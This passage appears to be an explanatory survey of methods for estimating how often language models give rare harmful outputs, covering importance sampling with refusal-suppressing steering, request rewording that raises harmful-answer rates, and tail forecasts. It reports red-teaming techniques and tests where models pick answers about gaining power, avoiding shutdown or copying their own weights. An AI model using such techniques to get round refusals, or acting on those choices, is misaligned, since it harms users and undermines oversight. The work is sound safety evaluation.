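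With 500 samples per request, the chosen setting's estimates were closer to the brute-force rates on every model than those from the other steering strengths tested. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) tested importance sampling using a copy of a model with the refusal direction removed, without tuning, and it did worse than the paper's own method. But the search can only use harmful responses that some setting on the grid produces, so if steering against refusal rarely leads to fictional answers, the search will rarely find one.

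### How far brute force can check the estimates

With 1,000 samples per request, the importance sampling estimates mostly agreed with brute-force rates from 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold saving, which matches the ratio of 10,000 to the 1,000 or 500 samples they used. With 500 samples, importance sampling could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and it found more requests with a nonzero rate than ordinary sampling did with 1,000.

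The saving in computing is smaller than the saving in samples, because the tester must run the original model over the altered model's text to get the weights. It is also far below the 10,000-fold saving in the equal-weights example, because real weights vary a great deal. The brute-force rates used as the standard are also imprecise. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 4.8 to about 18 in 10,000. If one is harmful, it runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower.

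Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful responses, so for Olmo-3-7B the comparison covers about 56 of the 313 requests. This also slightly distorts the comparison for requests with low rates. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 draws, and when it does, brute force estimates its rate at one in 10,000 or more. Importance sampling could estimate that request's rate correctly and still appear to underestimate it.

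The same method worked for behavior unrelated to refusal. Angell and colleagues used 20 harmless but leading questions per trait to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, a hoax animal. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it could find no reliable information and sometimes described the octopus as a real species from the Indo-Pacific.

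The steering directions came from comparing the models' activations when a system prompt encouraged the trait with their activations when it didn't. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted only if it scored at least 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in these tests. The rates don't describe normal use, because the questions were chosen to elicit these traits and ordinary questions almost never do.

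### Rewording a request can change its rate a thousandfold

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much a request's rate depends on its wording. They had another model, Grok-3, produce 25 rewrites of each StrongREJECT request, without telling it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused four requests about biological threats, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The table gives the estimated rates for the original wording and the worst of the 25 rewrites for two requests about prejudice, picked at random.

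| Model | Request A, original | Request A, worst rewrite | Request B, original | Request B, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.0015 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0014 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

The smallest estimates deserve little trust. A rate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ means one harmful response in 200 billion, and 10,000 clean draws can rule out only rates about 60 million times higher. Errors from missing responses also tend to make such estimates too low. The claim that a rewrite raised Phi-4's rate on request A by a factor of 300 million therefore depends entirely on the weights. Brute-force sampling can check Qwen2.5-7B's change on request B, which rose more than 2,000-fold, from 2 in 10,000 to nearly one in two.

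The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the worst rewrites by ordinary sampling. They drew 100 responses to each of 100 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites produced a harmful response. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The large differences are therefore real, even if the exact size of the smallest rates is uncertain.

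It is less clear whether a rewrite is still the same request. Angell and colleagues judged their rewrites to be generally equivalent, but at least one of their published examples leaves out the user's admission of trickery, which makes the request look milder. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature zero. They sent each request in its original form, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of Chinese and English, and with a hypothetical framing. Their judge rated the hypothetical version as keeping the original intent 82% of the time and the other rewrites at least 92% of the time.

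Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Excluding rewordings that had lost the original intent barely changed the result. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, no safe verdict turned unsafe, so chance doesn't account for the difference. No single rewording was worse across all the models, and most of the significant effects were toward safer responses. The same rewordings made models refuse 6% to 18% of a set of harmless prompts that they had answered in the original wording.

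The two studies measure different things. Angell and colleagues report the worst result from 25 rewrites, which is always at least as bad as the result from any one of them. The relevant number for deployment is the average over the wordings that users choose, and a single bad wording can account for most of that average. Suppose users word a request in 26 equally common ways, and the elicitation probability is one in a million for 25 of them and 0.19 for the other. The average is then about 0.0073, or 7,300 times the probability for a typical wording.

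### Predicting the worst of a new set of queries

Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk from queries outside the test. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment, and tried to predict the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold $\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries at or below the threshold, that chance is

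$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of evaluation queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The predictions matched the deployment set well at the thresholds tested.

The match is less impressive than it sounds because the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split of the rewrites would put versions of nearly every request in both. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request land in the deployment set is about one in 7,500. The new queries in this test are therefore almost all rewordings of requests already in the evaluation set, while real users also send requests that nobody tested.

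The method also can't predict a value above the largest one measured. The evaluation set has about 2,300 queries, and for any threshold above its highest estimate, $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the predicted chance is zero however many queries users send. For any threshold below the highest estimate, at least one evaluation query in 2,300 exceeds it, so for a million new queries the formula gives a chance of practically 1. At deployment scale, the method therefore predicts that the worst query will be exactly as bad as the worst one in the test. Predicting anything worse requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Angell and colleagues discuss extreme value theory but don't use its limiting formulas in this test, whereas Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on them.

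### Limits of the method

The models were small by current standards, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and answered one message at a time without a separate reasoning stage. The table's percentages may not apply to the much larger models that most people now use, or to services that add filters around a model. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to reasoning models by weighting the reasoning and the answer together, and to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights across turns. Both extensions add tokens to each response, which lets the weights vary more, so they would probably need a closer match between the models or many more samples.

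Steering also requires access to a model's weights, which outside testers of closed models usually don't have. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for a method that needs only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's response, which some services allow.

Importance sampling does not correct the judge's mistakes. In the example with equal weights, a harmful response has a weight of 0.0002. A refusal has a weight of about 2, because the original model almost always refuses and the altered model refuses half the time. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 1,000 samples, that mistake adds 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true rate. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 adds 0.001 on average, the same error as in ordinary sampling.

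## Other ways to estimate the probability of a rare output

Steering a model and reweighting its responses is one of several ways to estimate a probability too small for plain sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four others. The work was done at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes such estimates can help prevent worst-case behavior by AI systems. The paper estimates how often a small language model, given a random text, ranks one particular token as the most probable next token. This is a much simpler problem than estimating how often a model gives harmful answers. All the randomness is in the input, so the rare event is a rare query that always gets the same response.

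Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as English words or hexadecimal digits, in which each token was drawn independently. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) texts of each kind. For each combination of model and kind of text, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 ($2^{16}$) runs of the model to estimate these probabilities. Plain sampling usually doesn't produce the target token even once in that many runs.

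### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the input. They favor texts that raise the model's score for the target token, then weight each text to correct for this bias. One adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. The other starts from a single text and repeatedly swaps one token, accepting or rejecting each swap by a rule that makes high-scoring texts come up more often. The swapping method did better on the larger models. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests that this is because interactions between tokens matter more in those models.

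The other two methods can work without finding a text that produces the target token. They estimate how often a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, would take values that make it output the target. The better of the two splits each text's activations into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts take values that each occur once in 10,000 texts. If the parts are independent, that happens once in 100 million texts, so a sample of 65,000 texts will almost certainly contain no case. But about 6.5 of those texts will have the right first part, and another 6.5 will have the right second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 produce the target. This gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. If the parts aren't independent,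 the estimate can be far too high or too low.

Searching for inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from activations, and both did better than plain sampling. But a search fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

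The setting was also far from real use. People don't type strings of independent tokens, and ARC points out that a developer worried about a single token could block it with a filter. Harmful behavior usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

### A fairer score and a search through activations

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

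where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, which was a problem because the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a curve, $ax^c + b$, and chose the constants that gave the lowest score.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that choosing those constants requires the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't have in practice. The constant $b$ also turns every zero estimate into a positive number fitted to the tokens in the test, so a method that found nothing is scored as if it had made a reasonable guess. Their own score stays finite at zero without fitted constants, and it has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

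They also propose a method that adapts a technique from physics, called adaptive multilevel splitting, to a model's activations. It starts with a population of typical activations and measures how far the target token is from being the model's top choice in each. It discards the activations that are furthest away, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random so that they spread out without falling below the threshold for survival. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target is the top choice. The estimate is the fractions that survived each round, multiplied together. If half survive every time and the target becomes the top choice after 27 rounds, the estimate is $0.5^{27}$, or about one in 134 million. The method only has to estimate a probability of one half in each round, which takes few samples.

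The random moves should produce only activations that real inputs could produce. Parulekar and Liu approximate this by fitting a statistical distribution to activations from sample texts and making the moves follow it. If the fitted distribution has the wrong tails, the estimate will be wrong, which seems to explain some severe underestimates on hexadecimal text. The population may also reach activations that no text can produce.

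Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates. The two input searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The new method takes more computing than pairing, and these results cover only tiny models and single tokens.

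### Copying promising partial answers

Methods from physics can also estimate how often a model writes responses with extreme values of some property. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut off a complete response at some token and have the model write a new ending. A rule that favors the property then accepts or rejects the new version. They repeat this with the rule at several strengths and combine the samples to estimate how often the model would produce extreme values without the rule. They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read or had unusually high or low probabilities.

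*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from protein simulation that works without altering the model. The model writes many responses at once, each with a weight. At set points, the software pauses generation, sorts the partial responses into groups, copies the members of small groups, and drops some members of large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behavior.

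Suppose the model starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and after a few tokens 990 look like refusals and ten look helpful. Weighted Ensemble makes 500 copies from each group. The copies of refusals share a total weight of 0.99, and the copies of helpful openings share 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If helpful openings lead to harmful answers a tenth of the time, there will be about 50 harmful responses with a total weight of about 0.001. Plain sampling would give one harmful response on average, so its estimate would typically be off by about 100%, compared with about 34% for Weighted Ensemble. Most of Weighted Ensemble's error comes from the first stage, because all 500 helpful copies descend from the same ten openings. If no response had opened helpfully, there would have been nothing to copy, and the estimate would have been zero.

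Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software sorts the partial responses. But poor sorting can make a single run less accurate than plain sampling. They tested this with TinyStories-33M, another small story model, and a prompt that produced a toxic story in about 1 in 80,000 responses. Each run had a budget of 14,336 responses. The table shows how many times more responses plain sampling would need to match each version's accuracy, so a figure below 1 means plain sampling was better.

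| How the software sorted partial stories | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By a toxicity score | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations, then by the toxicity score | 1.01 to 2.16 |

The best version only halved the number of responses needed. Across 40 runs, its estimates averaged $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard deviation of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, so a single run could easily be off by more than the rate itself. But it gave a nonzero estimate in 97% of runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in only about 16%.

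Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 responses per run. In their most detailed results, which are for Llama, Weighted Ensemble was more accurate than the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. On disinformation requests, for example, its average estimate was off by 14%, compared with 31% for importance sampling. But these events were not very rare. The original Llama model gives harmful responses to the disinformation requests 2.6% of the time. The rate was 2.9% among Weighted Ensemble's responses and 2.3% among importance sampling's. Importance sampling with a well-steered model should produce harmful responses far more often than the original model does, so this was probably not a fair test of the method.

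Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after a test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a story from 5 to 3 and reused their old samples. Importance sampling, which had concentrated on the most toxic stories, underestimated the new rate by 58%. Most versions of Weighted Ensemble were within 3%, because their samples still came from the original model.

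Sorting by activations requires access to the model's internals. Outside testers of a closed model could sort by a judge's scores alone, but this did worse than plain sampling on the toxic stories.

### Extrapolating from a less safe copy

The method that Pernice and Aranguri propose uses a copy of the model that refuses less. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version without its refusal direction, and at each token they combined the two models' scores:

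$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{altered}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the altered one. The share of responses that comply with a harmful request falls as $\alpha$ rises. Pernice and Aranguri found that once this share is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly with $\alpha$. They therefore measure the share at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common enough to observe, then extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

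Suppose 30 of 100 responses comply at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 3 of 100 at $\alpha = 0.7$. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so extending the line gives an estimate of 3 in 100,000 for the original model. But the second count could easily have been 5 or 1 by chance. With 5, the estimate would be about 8 times higher, and with 1, about 80 times lower. The real procedure uses smaller steps and usually more points, which reduces this error. But it can't correct for a line that bends before reaching the original model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

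The method was tested on HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. Sampling 100,000 responses to each request showed which ones the model ever complied with, and each method was scored on how well its estimates separated those requests from the rest. The tested method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling from the untuned altered model.

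This measures how well a method ranks requests but gives little evidence that the estimated rates are correct. If every estimate were 100 times too low, the ranking would be the same. The 30-fold saving is good evidence that the method can find the requests most likely to fail, but weaker evidence that it can predict how many failures a service will have. The method also needs a less safe copy of the model, which developers often have.

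### Sampling realistic examples

Developers may also want to see what a rare failure looks like. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, call this behavior posterior sampling. It means drawing from the model's own distribution, restricted to the responses that show the behavior:

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{if the response } y \text{ shows the behavior, and 0 otherwise,}$$

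where $p(S)$ is the probability of the behavior. If a model swears in anger nine times as often as in jest, the examples should have the same proportions. Rejection sampling, which means drawing from the original model and keeping only the responses that show the behavior, does this perfectly. But for a behavior with a probability of one in 100,000 it takes about 100,000 draws to get each example.

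To measure how close methods that use less compute come, Xun and colleagues sampled a billion short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million to each of 20 prompts. They chose behaviors that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character, and built 21 tasks with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. To pass, a sampler must produce the behavior in at least 10% of its responses and use at most twice as much compute per response as the original model. The benchmark scores each sampler with two Kullback–Leibler divergences. One is large if the sampler rarely produces examples that the original model does produce, and the other if the sampler's examples are unlikely under the original model.

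Steering and system prompts that ask for the behavior took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning the model on examples from rejection sampling kept improving and caught up after about a million runs. To reduce compute, other training methods use the partly trained sampler's own responses, which show the behavior more often. None of them clearly beat plain rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning for the same compute. On the rarest tasks they usually failed because they produced too few examples to learn from.

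In one task, the model had to explain the phrase "get sandbagged", and the behavior was swearing. The fine-tuned sampler scored 3.1 and 4.3 on the two measures and wrote plausible explanations that contained a swear word. The best prompt scored about 25 on both, and its examples barely answered the question. Steering scored 50.0 (the maximum) and 47.3, and mostly produced gibberish.

These scores also matter for importance sampling, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the first divergence, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula. A score of 25 implies tens of billions of samples, while plain sampling finds this behavior about once in 18,000 draws. The formula is only a rough guide, but Xun and colleagues found that samplers with lower divergences estimated the rate more accurately. Angell and colleagues let the original model take over partway through a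 response, which lowered both divergences for every method they tried it on.

Prompts and steering also scored poorly on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In a test with longer responses, explicitly instructing the small model to directly encourage the user to commit suicide never raised the rate of that behavior to 10%.

### Checking an estimate against the truth

The table compares what each method needs and how rare an event researchers have used to check it.

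| Method | Access needed | Kind of event | Lowest probability checked by brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input search and activation pairing (Wu and Hilton) | Model internals | One next token, over random texts | About 1 in a billion |
| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | Model internals | One next token, over random texts | About 1 in a billion |
| Importance sampling with steering (Angell and colleagues) | Model internals | Harmful response to a fixed request | About 1 in 10,000 |
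| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Model internals, or a judge's scores for a weaker version | Response to a fixed prompt that scores above a threshold | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Extrapolation from a less safe copy (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from both models | Any pass-or-fail result | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking only |

Even the figures in the last column are uncertain, because the true rate is estimated by sampling. In $N$ draws, an event with probability $p$ appears about $Np$ times, and the estimated rate typically has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$ of the true value. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion texts contain only about four cases of a token with a probability of one in a billion, so the error is about 48%. Liu and colleagues had about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so the error is about 28%. They report that the averages of their best versions differed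 from the sampled rate by 1% to 4%, but the sampling error is too large to tell which of those versions was most accurate.

Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 occurrences of the event. If the event has a probability of one in a billion, that means 100 billion draws for a single query, or 100 days of traffic at a billion responses a day. Wu and Hilton could take billions of draws because each was a single token from a tiny model and needed no judge. For whole responses from large models, researchers can check these methods only on fairly common events and must then assume that the methods still work on rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as guarantees.

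## Extrapolating from a thousand test queries to a large deployment

We can estimate one query's elicitation probability accurately and still not know how dangerous the untested queries are, and these usually include the most dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 test queries and use them to forecast the highest probabilities among tens of thousands of new queries. Their method needs test queries from the same distribution as real use and an elicitation probability for each. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling can estimate those probabilities with less computation than brute force.

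### Three measures of risk

All the forecasts depend on $Q_p(n)$, the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$P\big(p_{\text{ELICIT}}(x) \ge Q_p(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

If the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, then $Q_p(100) = 10^{-6}$. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but the value for a million queries has to come from extrapolation. Jones and colleagues use $Q_p$ to forecast three quantities:

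- The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, and the forecast is simply $Q_p(n)$. This measure matters most when people look for the prompt that works best and then share it.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $Q_p(n') = \tau$, the frequency is $1/n'$. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts the queries that produce the behavior more often than not.
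- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one response shows the behavior when the model answers each of $n$ queries once. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues give each simulated query a random rank and look up the elicitation probability for that rank. They use the test data for ordinary ranks and the extrapolation for extreme ones.

There is about a 63% chance that at least one of $n$ queries has a risk above $Q_p(n)$, so $Q_p(n)$ is not an upper limit on the worst-query risk. Similarly, a one-in-a-million behavior has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million responses.

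### Why the tail might be a straight line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in 10,000 has −2.2, one half has 0.37, and 0.99 has 4.6. Scores can take any value, so a line drawn through them never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a line. It describes the largest value in a sample, roughly as the central limit theorem describes the average. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a batch of queries and records the highest score in each batch. If the distribution of these maxima, after shifting and rescaling, settles into a fixed shape as the batches grow, that shape must be one of three. Quantities with very heavy tails lead to the Fréchet distribution, many with an upper limit lead to the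 reverse Weibull, and many in between, including the normal and exponential distributions, lead to the Gumbel.

For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the share of maxima above a score $x$ is

$$1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\big) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $x$ is large, so the logarithm of that share is about $-x/\beta + \mu/\beta$, a straight line. The same slope applies to single queries. For a high enough score, the chance that a batch contains a query above it is about the batch size times the chance for one query, and multiplying by a constant only shifts the logarithm up or down. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, then far enough into the tail

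$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. Each fixed step up in score leaves the same fraction of the queries.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape because of an analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more compute, the log of its average error falls roughly linearly with the log of compute. Trying more queries is also a kind of search, so they suggest that the score of the best query should rise linearly with $\log n$. This is a reason to try a linear fit, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

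By definition, a share $1/n$ of queries has a score above $Q_\psi(n)$, the score that corresponds to $Q_p(n)$. Substituting into the line gives

$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The paper by Jones and colleagues prints this last formula with $\log n - b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it and is probably a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the version with the plus sign. Converting scores back into probabilities gives a power law for the logarithm of the forecast:

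$$-\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

To find $a$ and $b$, Jones and colleagues fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is paired with a share of 1/1,000, the second highest with 2/1,000, and so on up to 10/1,000. This is called the Gumbel-tail method.

### A forecast worked by hand

Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. At these two thresholds, $-\log p$ is 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold rise in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold rise divides it by 1.5 again.

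| Queries | $-\log p$ of the forecast | Worst-query forecast | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 | 74% |

The line has $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 0.99 for the top 0.1% of queries, but the test measured 0.0001.

The aggregate risk rises much faster than the worst-query risk. This line implies an average elicitation probability of about 1.3 in a million across all queries, or about 1,300 bad responses a day if the model gives a billion. A million queries would probably produce at least one bad response, although the worst query among them would do so only about one time in 15. About nine-tenths of the average comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain only about one of these.

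The same line gives a behavior frequency of about one in 2.4 billion for a threshold of 0.5. About once every two and a half days, a service with a billion queries a day would receive a query that fails more than half the time.

Even if the line were known exactly, the largest elicitation probability would vary by chance, falling between about 0.04 and 0.2 in nine out of ten deployments of a million queries. Errors in the line matter more. If the estimated cutoff for the top 0.1% of queries had been an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.42. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, it would be 0.0013. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and Jones and colleagues list it as a limitation.

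### Forecasting harmful answers

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. To imitate people who don't know the answer, they discarded any query that contained its key word. They then computed the probability that the model under test would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This takes one run of the model per query and doesn't require sampling or a judge.

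Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before training as helpful assistants). For each model, they divided the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and calculates the expected maximum from that curve.

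The main measure of accuracy was the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The table gives the average errors, including those for a separate test on misaligned choices.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, harmful key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
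| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the worst query, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 2,500. Jones and colleagues highlight a higher figure in their summary for general readers, 86% within a factor of ten, but it applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. In absolute terms, the errors averaged less than 0.02 because nearly all the probabilities were tiny.

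Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, but the baseline's only from 2.4 to 2.3. One would expect this if the top ten of 100 queries are still too ordinary to show the shape of the tail.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding on a release, and the baseline's underestimates were also larger.

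The gap between the two methods' errors was widest for behavior frequency. For these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the answer's key word after the model has written the start of the harmful sentence, which is larger than the probability of the whole sentence. They forecast only frequencies below one in the number of test queries, so that a typical test would contain no case. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 and the baseline's by about 4,500. A small error in the height of the tail becomes a very large error in frequency, because queries that exceed a slightly higher threshold can be many times rarer. The baseline also got worse with more test queries, perhaps because larger tests left only the rarer cases to forecast.

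Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts of aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries by sampling repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, which slightly understates the true risk in the larger mock deployments. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 330 for the baseline.

### Answers in any wording

A model can reveal the same information in many sentences, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk, and the distribution of that probability across queries may have a differently shaped tail. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each topic, they drew 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and measured the share that contained the key word anywhere. For topics where fewer than ten queries had produced the key word, they drew 500 responses to each query. They excluded any topic where a query in an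 initial sample of 100 had an elicitation probability above one half.

The average log error for the worst query was 0.17, far lower than in the fixed-sentence tests, partly because the task was easier. The mock deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were high enough for the behavior to appear in 100 draws, which left much less room for errors of several powers of ten. The paper gives the average absolute error as 0.172 in its body and 0.12 in its appendix. Using the largest value in the test set as the forecast, without extrapolation, gave an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47.

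In some deployments, the worst query produced the behavior in more than half of its responses, although no test query had. The forecast was also above one half in 75% of these cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the method would forecast such a query where none appeared. The "true" values were also noisy because they were estimated from 100 draws per query. The highest observed share among 10,000 queries was probably raised partly by chance, so both the forecast and the "true" value are probably too high.

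Finding the key word in a response is also weak evidence that the response is useful, because a refusal or a vague or wrong answer can contain it.

### Misaligned choices and the red-team budget

The same method can forecast what a model does for ordinary customers. An unlucky system prompt could make a model act badly for every user of a product that uses it. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 different tones. They then asked the same model 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer that involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability of a system prompt is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under that prompt.

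For the worst system prompt, the Gumbel-tail method's average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues summarize this as 2.5 times lower error, but many of these forecasts were easy because some system prompt in the test set had already made the model prefer the misaligned answer. Where none had, the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. On averages over random sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. The Gumbel-tail method still underestimated the worst prompt only 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the baseline.

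A forecast can also help a red team (testers who play the attacker) decide how to spend a limited budget. The team might have a cheap model write 50,000 attack queries, or pay ten times as much per query for a better model to write 5,000. Jones and colleagues drew a few hundred queries from each model, forecast the best attack each would find, and chose the model with the higher forecast. This choice was right in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that was more often the right choice would have been correct in 54%. The forecast's accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' best attacks differed by more than a factor of 100. In many of the other settings the attacks were about equally good, so a wrong choice made little difference.

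### A built-in overestimate

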